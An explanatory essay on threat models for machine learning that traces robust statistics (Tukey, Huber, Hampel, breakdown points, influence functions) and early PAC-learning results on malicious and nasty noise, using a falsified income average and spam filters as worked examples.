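# Threat models for machine learning: what an attacker can do and wants, explained through the shifted mean

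## What a threat model states, and the shifted mean as an example

In computer security, a threat model describes the goals, abilities and knowledge of the attacker that a system should withstand. Machine learning also needs threat models, because a learning system takes its behaviour from data, and its builders rarely control where all the data come from. For example, a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail also trains on the mail that spammers send. Whoever writes part of the training data has some influence over the result, and in practice the system's builders need to know how much.

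The simplest case with an exact answer is the shifted mean, which involves no neural network. An attacker falsifies some of an analyst's numbers before the analyst averages them, and the average moves. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem since the 1960s, under the name of robust statistics. The damage can be negligible or unlimited, depending on details of the attacker that a casual description would leave out.

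### Goal, capability and knowledge

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". It counts knowledge as a capability, and its attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training set. Most later authors list knowledge separately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists goals, knowledge and capabilities. So do *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who cooperate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six headings, but the extra three (the stage of the attack, the part of the system within reach, and how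 long the effect lasts) mostly subdivide capabilities.

The goal is the outcome the attacker wants. Someone attacking an average may want to shift it as far as possible, or only just past the threshold that triggers a payment.

Capability is what the attacker can access or change, and how much of it. For falsified data, the main measure is the corrupted fraction, ε, which is the share of the data the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues remark that if the attacker has arbitrary control over all of the training data, it is hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful, so they mostly study attackers with partial control. Capability also includes what the attacker can put into the share it controls. For example, when a defender labels training examples by hand, an attacker can submit any message but cannot choose its label.

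An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker has the training data and every detail of the model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only what the defender can easily replace after a leak, such as a key. Barreno and colleagues similarly prefer overestimating an attacker to underestimating one.

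Suppose someone claims that an estimator (a recipe for computing an estimate from data) is robust, but doesn't say against which attacks. A critic can fake every record, wreck the estimate and declare the claim refuted. Or the person who made the claim can answer each successful attack by saying it was not the sort intended, so that nothing ever refutes the claim. This is what Carlini and colleagues mean when they write that without a threat model, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". A stated threat model also limits which attacks a critic can count as refutations. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a larger change may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not refute the claim.

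### The statistics the example needs

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity, and a sample is a set of observations drawn from it. For example, a sample might be the yearly incomes of ten people, in thousands: 22, 26, 28, 31, 34, 36, 40, 45, 58 and 80. The mean is their sum divided by ten, which is 40. The median is the middle value when the incomes are sorted. With ten incomes, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which is 35.

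Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which is 274.6 here. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is about 16.6. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If two households earn 30 and 50 and pay rents of 8 and 12, multiplying each household's deviation from the mean income by its deviation from the mean rent gives 20, so the covariance, the average of these products, is 20. A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve determined completely by its mean and variance. About 95% of its values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so a Gaussian with mean 40 and standard deviation 10 puts about 95% of incomes between 20 and 60.

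Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any single event differs between them. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1, because the probability of heads differs by 0.1 and no event's probability differs by more. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value.

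### One false income in ten

Let μ be the true mean. A share 1−ε of the points is honest and averages μ. The attacker places the remaining share ε at μ + v, where v is the gap between the false points and the truth. The average of everything is then

(1−ε)μ + ε(μ + v) = μ + εv,

so the estimate misses the truth by ε‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v (for single numbers, simply its size). Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, use this formula to explain what an attacker on a mean is trying to do. The miss is the displacement. It is a product of two quantities, one for how many points the attacker holds and one for how far away those points can lie.

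With the ten incomes, ε is 0.1. The attacker takes the record of the person who earns 40 and changes it to 540. The false value lies 500 above the true mean, so the formula gives a displacement of 50, and indeed the ten numbers now sum to 900 and average 90. (The person who earned exactly the mean makes the formula exact. Overwriting somebody else changes the result a little, which matters below.)

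Collecting more data does not reduce this shift. The sampling error of a mean shrinks as the sample grows, and for incomes with this spread it is typically about 5 with ten people and 0.5 with a thousand. But if the attacker still controls a tenth of the records and enters values 500 too high, the mean shifts by 50 in both cases.

In this attack's threat model, the attacker's goal is to move the mean as far from 40 as possible, and their capability is to overwrite one given record out of ten with any number. The only knowledge they need is that the analyst will take a mean. The mean has no protection against this attacker, since an entry of 5,040 would have moved it by 500 and larger entries would move it further, without limit. The median of the falsified list is still 35 because, as NIST's statistics handbook explains, the median depends on the ranks of the values and so doesn't depend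 on how extreme the largest or smallest ones are.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose first that the form rejects any income outside 0 to 100. The same attacker can now add at most 60 to the record or subtract at most 40, so the mean rises by at most 6 or falls by at most 4. In general, if no false point can be further than R from the true value, the mean moves by at most εR. A crude range check therefore reduces the possible damage from unlimited to modest without changing the estimator.

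The check also rejects the honest person who earns 120. Whether 100 is a sensible limit depends on what honest incomes look like, which the description of the attacker doesn't cover. Statisticians therefore state their assumptions about honest data separately. Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane's textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* requires a robust estimation problem to specify the clean data (here, the honest incomes), the quantity to estimate, and the contamination. Without an assumption about the clean data, an extreme value could be a forgery or a real income far from the rest, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) adds that stronger assumptions allow better recovery but hold in fewer situations.

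The next attacker can choose which record to overwrite, but the range check still applies. An attacker who has not seen the list has to pick blindly and can, on average, raise the mean by the same 6 or lower it by the same 4, so raising it is the better bet. An attacker who has seen the list can raise the mean by 7.8 by replacing the lowest income, 22, with 100, or lower it by 8 by replacing the highest, 80, with 0. Seeing the list therefore doubles the drop the attacker can expect to cause and makes lowering the mean the better attack. The formula ε‖v‖ accounts only for where the false point lands. When an attacker replaces points instead of adding them, the shift also depends on the honest values removed.

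An attacker has more directions to choose from when each record holds several numbers. Suppose each person reports an income and a rent, so that v is a vector in the plane. If one record in ten is false, with income 30 too high and rent 40 too high, then ‖v‖ = 50 (by Pythagoras). The mean income rises by 3 and the mean rent by 4, a displacement of length 5. With the same ‖v‖, an attacker who cares only about rents can overstate the rent by 50 and leave the income correct, which raises the mean rent by 5.

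Many false records shift the mean furthest when they all lie in the same direction from the truth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are false, each at distance 50 from the truth. If they all lie in the same direction, the mean again moves by 5. If they lie in random directions, they mostly cancel and the mean typically moves by about 0.5, because 100 random arrows of equal length add up to roughly ten times the length of one. An experimenter who tests an estimator with random errors will therefore underestimate a coordinated attacker by a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues give a similar caution about published evaluations. In their scheme, a test of one fixed disturbance against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence.

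A change of goal can make an attack easier or impossible. Suppose a district receives a grant if its mean income is below 38. The attacker now needs to lower the mean by just over 2, not move it as far as possible. With ε = 0.1, a false point just over 20 below the mean is enough. Changing the 40 to 19 brings the mean to 37.9. The new entry passes the range check that stopped the entry of 540, and it is close to an honest income of 22, so a clerk looking for outliers would have little reason to question it.

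An attacker who wants to push the mean above a line at 50 must replace at least two records. Replacing one record with a value in the permitted range raises the mean to at most 47.8, even if the attacker can see the list. Replacing both 22 and 26 with 100 raises it to 55.2. For an attacker with a threshold τ to cross, the formula is more useful rearranged as ε = τ/‖v‖, which gives the share of the data the attacker must replace.

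If the grant depends on a median above 37, an attacker can get it by replacing the income of 22 with anything from 40 upwards, which raises the median from 35 to 38. The claim that the median is robust is therefore incomplete without the attacker's goal. It holds for the ten incomes if the attacker wants to move the median arbitrarily far, but not if the attacker only wants to push it above 37. The claim that the mean is not robust is also incomplete. In a yes-or-no poll coded as 1 and 0, an attacker who controls 1% of the answers can move the mean by at most one percentage point, which is robust enough for many purposes.

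### When nobody attacks

The same algebra applies to accidental errors. Suppose that for one record in a hundred, a clerk enters the full amount instead of the amount in thousands, so that 40 becomes 40,000. Then ε is 0.01, v is about 39,960, and the mean rises by about 400, ten times its true value.

An analyst assumes that the data come from a convenient family of distributions, often the Gaussians. Diakonikolas and Kane observe in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* that this assumption is only ever approximately valid. In this interpretation, ε measures the error in the assumption as the total variation distance between the real distribution and the nearest member of the assumed family. Hopkins and colleagues call this "model misspecification" and describe it as the original statistical motivation for the framework.

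Total variation distance captures only the first factor in ε‖v‖, how often two distributions disagree, and not how far apart their values are when they do. The clerk's errors change the mean income by 400, but the total variation distance between the recorded and correct incomes is only about 0.01. Two Gaussians with standard deviation 10 and means 40 and 41 are further apart, at about 0.04, by a formula in the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025).

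Modeling an attacker is useful even when the concern is clerks, partly because ordinary testing misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. If a determined adversary cannot cause the failure, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause it either. For the estimation problem, this inference has a short proof.

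The proof needs a coupling, which is a way of drawing from two distributions together. For the two coins above, we can pick a random number between 0 and 1, and have the fair coin show heads if the number is below 0.5 and the biased coin show heads if it is below 0.6. Each coin still has the right probability of heads. They disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens with probability 0.1, the total variation distance between them. Such a coupling exists for any two distributions. If we lay one probability curve over the other, then with probability equal to the area under both curves, we draw a single value from that shared area and use it for both. Otherwise, we draw each value from the part where its own curve is higher. The two values then differ with probability equal to the total variation distance, and no coupling can make them differ less often.

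Suppose an estimator has a guarantee against every attacker who sees the whole sample and overwrites a fraction ε of it. The real distribution D is at distance ε from D₀, the nearest distribution in the assumed family. We draw n pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) from the coupling, with the X values following D₀ and the Y values following D. The analyst receives the Y values. An attacker could have produced the same list by starting from the X values, a clean sample from D₀, and overwriting Xᵢ with Yᵢ wherever the two differ. The guarantee covers every attacker within the budget, including this imaginary one, so the estimator comes close to the mean of D₀.

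The number of differing pairs is random, so the budget needs some slack. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, the expected number is 100, give or take about 10. Hopkins and colleagues allow the attacker 2ε, or 200 records here, which the count will practically never exceed. The University of Washington lecture shows that any fixed margin above ε is enough, and that the probability of the count exceeding the budget falls exponentially as the sample grows. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) uses the same method to build an attacker from a coupling, counting the disagreements and checking that the replacements stay within the corruption budget.

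The argument applies to the mean of the idealised distribution D₀, not the mean of D. If the one record in a hundred that reads 40,000 is a typing error, the analyst wants the mean of D₀. If it belongs to someone who earns 40 million, an estimate near 40 describes the other 99 people well but would badly mislead a tax office trying to predict its revenue. No estimator can distinguish these cases, because the records are the same in both.

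A guarantee that covers only misspecification may fail against an attacker. A wrong assumption is wrong in the same way whatever sample is drawn, but an attacker can look at the sample first and then pick the record worth changing, as the attacker who replaced the income of 80 did. The University of Washington lecture nevertheless describes the two settings as essentially equivalent for nearly all results in the field.

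## 1960 to 1983: Contaminated samples and the worst shift of the median

In 1960 the Princeton statistician John Tukey asked how common estimators perform when almost all of a sample comes from a single Gaussian distribution. In his example, most measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and a fraction ε come from a second Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3, as if a careless but honest observer had taken them.

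### What a tenth of careless readings costs

Both distributions have the same centre, so the mean of a large sample is still near the truth, but it is less precise. A careless reading has variance 9, so the mixture has variance (1−ε) + 9ε = 1 + 8ε. With ε = 0.1, the mean fluctuates as if every reading had variance 1.8. Statisticians measure this loss as efficiency. An estimator is 70% efficient if the best estimator for the same data needs only 70% as many observations to be equally precise. On clean Gaussian data the mean is fully efficient and the median only 64%. According to Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70% in Tukey's mixture at ε = 0.1. The median is then about as efficient as the mean, while a mean that drops the top and bottom 6% of the readings stays roughly 95% efficient or better for all ε from 0 to 0.1.

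Estimates of spread are far more fragile. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended the average absolute deviation in 1914, and the statistician Ronald Fisher had answered that the standard deviation is 12% more efficient on Gaussian data. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts how Tukey reopened the dispute as a quiz, telling readers to think long and carefully and then turn over two pages. Two careless readings in a thousand are enough to wipe out Fisher's advantage. (Tukey printed a figure ten times higher, which Peter Huber later corrected.)

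Others had used such mixtures before Tukey. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) judges that Tukey was the first to see how sensitive the standard procedures are to deviations that look negligible. About two-thirds of the careless readings fall within three standard deviations of the centre, as do nearly all the good ones.

Outliers can be hard to recognise and delete without a robust estimate to start from, and several of them can mask one another, as Loh (2023) warns in *Robust statistics*. In a short list, even a single outlier can escape detection. When the attacker changes 40 to 540 in the list of ten incomes, the false entry raises the mean to 90 and the standard deviation to 151. It then lies 2.98 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule that deletes everything beyond three keeps it. The rule would also keep an entry of a million, because in a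 list of ten no value can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Distance from the median is a better test. Half of the falsified list lies within 9.5 of the median, and the entry of 540 is 53 times that distance away.

### Huber's model as a threat model

In 1964 Huber replaced Tukey's wide Gaussian with an arbitrary distribution. In his model the data come from

F = (1−ε)Φ + εH,

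where Φ is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred on the value the analyst wants, and H can be anything. This is additive contamination. As a threat model, it makes H the attacker's move and ε the budget. Each observation is an honest draw from Φ with probability 1−ε and a draw from H otherwise, so a sample of 1,000 with ε = 0.1 contains about 100 false points, give or take 10.

The attacker may know Φ, ε and the estimator, but is oblivious because they must choose H before the sample exists. Unlike the attacker who overwrote the income of 80, this attacker also cannot choose which honest values to remove.

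The model does not specify the attacker's goal. Huber solved it for two goals and obtained a different estimator for each, as *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) describes.

### An attacker who wants a noisy estimate

If H must be symmetric about the true centre, false values on the two sides balance, and the attacker can only make the estimate fluctuate more. *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science* (Ronchetti, 2020) describes Huber's treatment as a game between two players, Nature and the Statistician. Nature picks the contamination, the Statistician picks the estimator, and Nature's payoff is the estimator's variance in large samples.

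The Statistician chooses among M-estimators, which take as the estimate the value T that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over the data, for some loss function ρ. The loss t²/2 gives the mean and |t| gives the median. Huber's loss joins the two:

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k.

To minimise it, we find the T at which the values ψ(xᵢ − T) sum to zero, where ψ is the slope of ρ. For Huber's loss, ψ(t) equals t, cut off at −k and k. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median. With k = 20, the Huber estimate for the ten honest incomes is 37.75. After the attacker changes one income from 40 to 540, the estimate rises to 40, while the mean rises from 40 to 90. The false entry counts as if it were 20 above the estimate, and so would an entry of a million.

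The choice of k comes from the minimax argument, which looks for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance. In large samples, n times the variance of an M-estimator approaches

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

where E is the average over the contaminated distribution, with its centre at 0, and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. The numerator measures how hard single observations pull on the estimate, and the denominator how firmly the data as a whole hold it in place. For the mean, ψ′ is 1 everywhere and V = (1−ε) + ε·E_H[x²], which the attacker can make as large as they like. Against Huber's estimator, the attacker does best to put every false value further than k from the centre, in equal shares on both sides. There ψ² has its maximum, k², and ψ′ is zero, so the false values add noise and do nothing to steady the estimate. Placing them further out gains nothing more.

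Among these best attacks, Huber found one to which his estimator is also the best reply. In that attack the contaminated data follow the curve (1−ε)φ(x) between −k and k, where φ is the Gaussian bell curve, and beyond k they have tails that fall off exponentially. If data really came from this distribution, the estimator with the smallest variance would be the one that makes the observed data most probable. Its ψ is the negative slope of the logarithm of the density, which is x in the middle and a constant ±k in the tails, and that is Huber's estimator. Neither player can then gain by changing their move alone. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which ties k to the budget:

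2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1−ε).

Here Φ(k) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below k. The equation gives k = 1.40 for ε = 0.05 and k = 1.14 for ε = 0.10.

In this game, each player's move is the best reply to the other's, so the analyst loses nothing by following Kerckhoffs' principle and announcing the estimator in advance.

Everything so far depends on H being symmetric. In *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, Huber (2009) called the assumption of exact symmetry "repugnant" and explained that he had made it because an asymmetric H shifts the estimate by an amount that stays the same as the sample grows, while the random error shrinks. In the limit only the shift would matter, and the theory would have led to the median, which he considered relatively inefficient.

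### An attacker who wants to shift the estimate

Now let H be lopsided. The mean's displacement again has no limit. Against the median, the attacker can do no better than put all the false values on one side. Suppose the honest data have centre 0 and the false values all lie far to the right. The median of the mixture is the point b with half of the total probability below it. Only honest values lie there, so

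(1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, and therefore b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the point with that much of the Gaussian below it. For ε = 0.05, Φ(b) has to be 0.526, and b is about 0.066 standard deviations. For ε = 0.10 it is about 0.140. The displacement then grows faster than the budget, to 0.43 at ε = 0.25 and 0.97 at ε = 0.40, and becomes unlimited at one half. If honest incomes are Gaussian with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, an attacker who supplies a tenth of the data can raise the median by 1.4, and it makes no difference whether the false incomes read 45 or 45 million.

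No estimator can guarantee a smaller worst displacement. Consider data whose density is (1−ε)φ(x) to the left of b and (1−ε)φ(x−2b) to the right. By the choice of b, each half has probability 1/2. An attacker can produce these data from honest values centred on 0 by adding false ones on the right. Another attacker can produce exactly the same data from honest values centred on 2b by adding false ones on the left. The analyst has no way to tell which happened, and any answer misses one of the two centres by at least b. In the example, the same list could come from a town with a mean income of 40 or from one with a mean of 42.8. (Loh sketches the argument with a pair of mirror-image attacks.)

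Worked out for ε = 0.10, with variances multiplied by the sample size and displacements in standard deviations, the formulas give:

| Estimator | Variance on clean data | Worst variance, symmetric H | Worst displacement, any H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber's, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 0.170 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 | 0.140 |

An analyst who ignores displacement altogether can reach badly wrong conclusions, even though the gap between 0.170 and 0.140 looks small. Fraiman and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, with all the false values four standard deviations above the centre, and computed the usual 95% confidence interval around a Huber estimate. With ε = 0.10, the interval contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20 observations, but only 39% of the time for samples of 200. The interval from the larger samples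 was a third as long but still centred on the wrong place.

How much the displacement matters depends on the sample size. Huber defended his symmetric model by arguing that random error usually outweighs displacement at the sample sizes and contamination rates found in practice. The median's random error is about 1.25/√n, which equals its worst displacement at roughly 9,800 observations if ε is 0.01, but at only 80 if ε is 0.10. Huber put the share of gross errors in real data typically between 1% and 10%, so his argument holds at the low end of that range but only for small samples at the high end.

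Statisticians also studied attackers who want to increase both the estimate's displacement and its random error. In *Robust Estimates of Location*, Jaeckel let the lopsided part of the contamination shrink as the sample grows, so that displacement and random error stay comparable, and judged estimators by their mean squared error. In 1968 Huber fixed the sample size, allowed any H, and minimised the probability that the estimate misses by more than a chosen distance in either direction. This is the right defence against an attacker who wants to push the estimate past a threshold. The solution was again Huber's estimator, with a k that depends on ε and the distance but not on the sample size. Fraiman and colleagues looked for the shortest confidence interval that stays valid under any H. Their optimum is also almost exactly a Huber estimator, but its k falls as data accumulate, so the estimator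 should move closer to the median. For 95% intervals and ε = 0.10, k is 0.79 with 20 observations and 0.34 with 500.

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) confirms that the median and Huber's estimator do not converge to the truth under asymmetric contamination, and shows that an estimator of Tukey's does. This estimator gives zero weight to observations beyond a certain distance, so false values far from the rest have no effect on it. The two towns above show that it cannot converge to the truth against every H, so the result must assume a more restricted kind of contamination. It also needs a reliable estimate of the spread, and Klooster and Nielsen find that the standard robust estimates are inconsistent under contamination.

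The theory also assumes that the honest data are symmetric around the quantity the analyst wants, but the ten incomes are not symmetric. Their mean is 40 and their median 35, so an analyst who reports the median as the mean is wrong by 5 even without an attack. Hampel cites incomes as data for which robust methods are unsuitable if the aim is to estimate the expected value. If no suitable model or truncation is available, he advises great care with the tails and "otherwise hope and pray".

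### The influence function: a very small budget

Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation approached the problem from the other end, with an attacker who has almost no budget. Write T(F) for the value an estimator approaches on ever more data from F, and δₓ for the distribution that always produces the value x. The influence function is

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1−t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t.

The influence function gives the displacement of an estimate per unit of budget when the attacker puts a tiny share of the data at x. For the mean it is x − μ, and multiplying by ε gives the shift of size ε‖v‖ from the previous section. For the median it is either 1/(2f(m)) or −1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density at the median m. For a standard Gaussian these values are about ±1.25.

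Around 1970 Tukey proposed a version for actual samples, the sensitivity curve. To compute it, we add an eleventh income x to the ten and multiply the change in the estimate by eleven. The mean's sensitivity is x − 40, which is 500 for an income of 540. The median moves from 35 to 36 if x is 36 or more, so its sensitivity never exceeds 11.

The gross-error sensitivity, the largest absolute value of the influence function, measures what the attacker gains from the best choice of x. For Huber's estimator with k = 1.14, it is 1.53. According to the course notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, no M-estimator with a non-decreasing ψ has a lower sensitivity on Gaussian data than the median, whose sensitivity is √(π/2), or about 1.25. Hampel looked for the estimator with the smallest variance on clean data among those whose sensitivity stays under a given limit, and again arrived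 at Huber's.

The notes explain the coincidence. If γ is the gross-error sensitivity and V₀ the variance on clean data, the worst variance under symmetric contamination is

V₀/(1−ε) + εγ²/(1−ε)².

For Huber's estimator at ε = 0.10, the two terms are 1.20 and 0.29, which add up to the 1.49 in the table. An analyst who minimises the worst variance therefore also penalises sensitivity to a single bad value. The notes describe this as a lucky accident. They attribute "a deep statistical meaning" to Hampel's problem and call Huber's "just a nice mathematical elaboration". That judgement seems fair when applied to attackers, since few would restrict themselves to symmetric false data.

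The influence function is a derivative, so its predictions get worse as the budget grows. It predicts a worst displacement of 1.25ε for the median. At ε = 0.10 that gives 0.125, while the exact value is 0.140. At ε = 0.25 it gives 0.31, while the exact value is 0.43. At ε = 0.50 it gives 0.63, although an attacker with that budget can move the median anywhere.

### The breakdown point: an unlimited shift

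Hampel's dissertation also introduced the breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can push an estimator arbitrarily far from the truth. He defined it for distributions, as how far the distribution of the data can depart from the model before the estimator becomes useless. Under additive contamination, we can find it by seeing where the worst displacement becomes infinite. The mean's is infinite for any ε above 0, so its breakdown point is 0. The median's becomes infinite at ε = 1/2, so its breakdown point is 1/2. For a trimmed mean that drops a fraction α of the observations at each end, the breakdown point is α, because an attacker who puts more than that on one side leaves some false values in the average.

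The finite-sample form of the breakdown point does not require a probability distribution. Suppose an attacker can replace m of the n numbers in a list with any values. The breakdown point is the smallest m/n for which the attacker can move the estimate without limit. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace this form to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

For the mean it is 1/n, since one record suffices. A trimmed mean that drops g values at each end withstands g false records, because every value that remains lies between the smallest and the largest honest one. With g + 1 false records at the top, one of them stays in the average, so the breakdown point is (g+1)/n. If we drop one income at each end, the honest list gives 37.25 and the list with the entry of 540 gives 42.25, but a second huge entry would move the result without limit. The median of ten incomes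 is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Four huge entries occupy the top four places and leave both middle values honest, while a fifth takes over the sixth place. The breakdown point is therefore 5/10. For an odd number of records it is slightly above one half, for example 6/11. (Loh counts the largest harmless number of false records, which is one fewer.)

No translation-equivariant estimator can do better than the median here. Translation-equivariant means that adding a to every observation adds a to the estimate. To prove the claim, let T be such an estimator and X a list of ten numbers, and suppose that overwriting any five of them moves T(X) by at most some bound B. Build a list Y by adding a to the last five numbers of X. Y differs from X in five places, so T(Y) is within B of T(X). Y also differs in five places from X + a, the list with a added to every number. Subtracting a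 from both lists gives the same comparison with X, so T(Y) is within B of T(X + a), which is T(X) + a. Then T(X) and T(X) + a are at most 2B apart. But the attacker can choose an a larger than 2B, so no such bound exists. The same argument works for any n, with half of the records rounded up, so in large samples the limit is 1/2.

The proof needs the equivariance. An "estimator" that answers 40 whatever the data are never breaks down, and is useless.

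The breakdown point assumes an opponent who can enter any number and wants an unlimited shift. If a range check keeps incomes between 0 and 100, no average or median can move without limit, so the breakdown point no longer separates good estimators from bad ones. It also does not measure large but finite shifts. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that his estimator has a breakdown point of 1/2, the same as the median's, although the two differ in worst displacement at every smaller budget. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion". By 2002 Huber thought that some people had exaggerated its importance. He considered it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to uncritically use one below 5%.

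### Who the opponent was

This literature usually dealt with accidents, like the clerk's wrong units, or with models that were only approximately right, rather than with attackers. Hampel collected reports on the frequency of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and measurements of the wrong population. One engineer put them at about 10% of typical engineering data, a spot check of medical records in a clinic found 8–12%, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% that were certain and another 2% that were suspected. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values is the rule rather than the exception.

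One of Hampel's examples used data on two sleeping drugs that Cushny and Peebles published in 1905. For decades, many textbooks had reprinted the ten differences between the drugs as a sample of Gaussian data. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, but the median is 1.30, and every other robust estimate Hampel tried fell between 1.24 and 1.40. Whether the 4.6 was a mistake or came from an unusual patient, it could pull the mean away from the rest without anyone intending it.

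A worst-case guarantee is a form of insurance against accidents, and Huber uses that word for protection against deviations too small to detect. An accident is unlikely to produce the most damaging H, so the actual harm will usually be smaller than the guarantee allows. A malicious attacker would look for the most damaging H, so the same calculation would then predict the actual harm. The bad intentions Hampel does mention are those of analysts who "lie with statistics" and might welcome a wider choice of methods. His more practical worry in 1973 was that computers were processing more and more data without a competent statistician looking at them.

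## 1985 to 2010: Malicious examples and the first threat models for machine learning

Huber and Hampel studied the worst case mostly to guard against accidents, but computer scientists soon began to consider a deliberate opponent. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, and *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) considers what happens if somebody falsifies some of those examples. The attacker now damages a rule, such as the one a filter uses to separate spam from legitimate mail, instead of a mean.

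In Valiant's model, an unknown target rule labels examples that are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The learner knows only a class of rules that contains the target. It must use the labelled examples to produce, with high probability, a hypothesis with error at most e. The error is the probability that the hypothesis mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A guarantee in this model must hold for every distribution.

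### False examples at random moments

Under malicious noise, the opponent controls each example with independent probability ε and can replace it with any message and any label. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* describes an opponent with unlimited computing power who knows the target rule, the distribution and the learner's current internal state. The model resembles Huber's additive contamination, except that a false example can depend on everything the learner has seen so far. In both models, the opponent cannot choose which honest examples disappear.

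In 1993 Kearns and Li proved that for practically every class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below e unless

ε < e/(1+e).

To see why, suppose that invoices make up a fraction e of all mail. One possible target rule treats invoices as spam, another treats them as legitimate, and the two agree about all other mail. If the first rule is true, the learner receives honest invoices labelled "spam" at a rate of (1−ε)e. The opponent uses every turn to submit an invoice labelled "legitimate", which happens at a rate of ε. If the second rule is true, the opponent does the reverse. The learner sees the same mixture in both cases if

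ε = (1−ε)e, and therefore ε = e/(1+e).

For e = 0.1, this is one example in eleven. Out of 1,100 examples, about 1,000 are honest, and 100 of those are invoices. The opponent adds 100 invoices with the opposite label. The learner then has 100 examples supporting each rule, and more data only produce a larger tie. Whichever rule it picks, if the other is correct, it mislabels every invoice, a tenth of all mail. An opponent who controls a larger share of the examples can produce the same tie by making the extra ones honest.

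This is the argument of the two towns again, with rules in place of mean incomes. (Kearns and Li's own proof needs four kinds of example, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately.)

A learner can match the limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Leaving sampling error aside, the true rule disagrees with at most a share ε of the data, so the chosen rule does too. If the chosen rule has error e on honest examples, it disagrees with at least (1−ε)e of all the data. So (1−ε)e ≤ ε, which gives e ≤ ε/(1−ε), the same limit solved for the error.

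However, finding that rule can take impractically long. Kearns and Li studied rules that require some features to be present and others to be absent. They showed that a fast algorithm approaching the limit with such rules would also improve on the best known approximation for set cover, a standard optimisation problem.

Random errors are far less harmful than malicious ones. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had studied a model in which each label flips with probability ε and the examples stay intact. Suppose 1,100 messages include about 110 invoices, and one label in eleven is wrong. The correct rule then matches the labels of about 100 invoices and contradicts about 10. With enough data, it would still match most of the labels if 49% of them were wrong.

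The learner's choice of data also affects how much malicious data it can tolerate. Suppose that a message is spam exactly when it contains one particular word out of 101, and that a learner trains on spam alone. Most spam contains all 101 words, but a fraction e lacks exactly one of the other 100, each equally often. The opponent adds fake spam that lacks the required word, as often as each of the other words is missing. The learner then cannot distinguish the required word from the rest. The opponent only has to imitate one rare kind of message, so controlling about e/100 of the data is enough. For e = 0.1 that is 0.1% of the data, compared with the 9% needed against a learner that trains on both spam and legitimate mail. Legitimate mail would reveal the required word because it never contains it.

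Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but the limit above does not hold for them. A filter that tosses a fair coin for every invoice mislabels half of them under either rule, so its error is e/2. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomised predictions halve the best guaranteed error in general, to ½·ε/(1−ε), and that a reasonable number of examples is enough to achieve this. A filter without coin tosses can do about as well if no single message is common, because it can fix a random answer for each message in advance.

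### An opponent who picks the examples

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the opponent see the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace with arbitrary ones. The number of replacements follows the same binomial distribution as under malicious noise. This is strong contamination by an adaptive attacker, applied to labelled examples.

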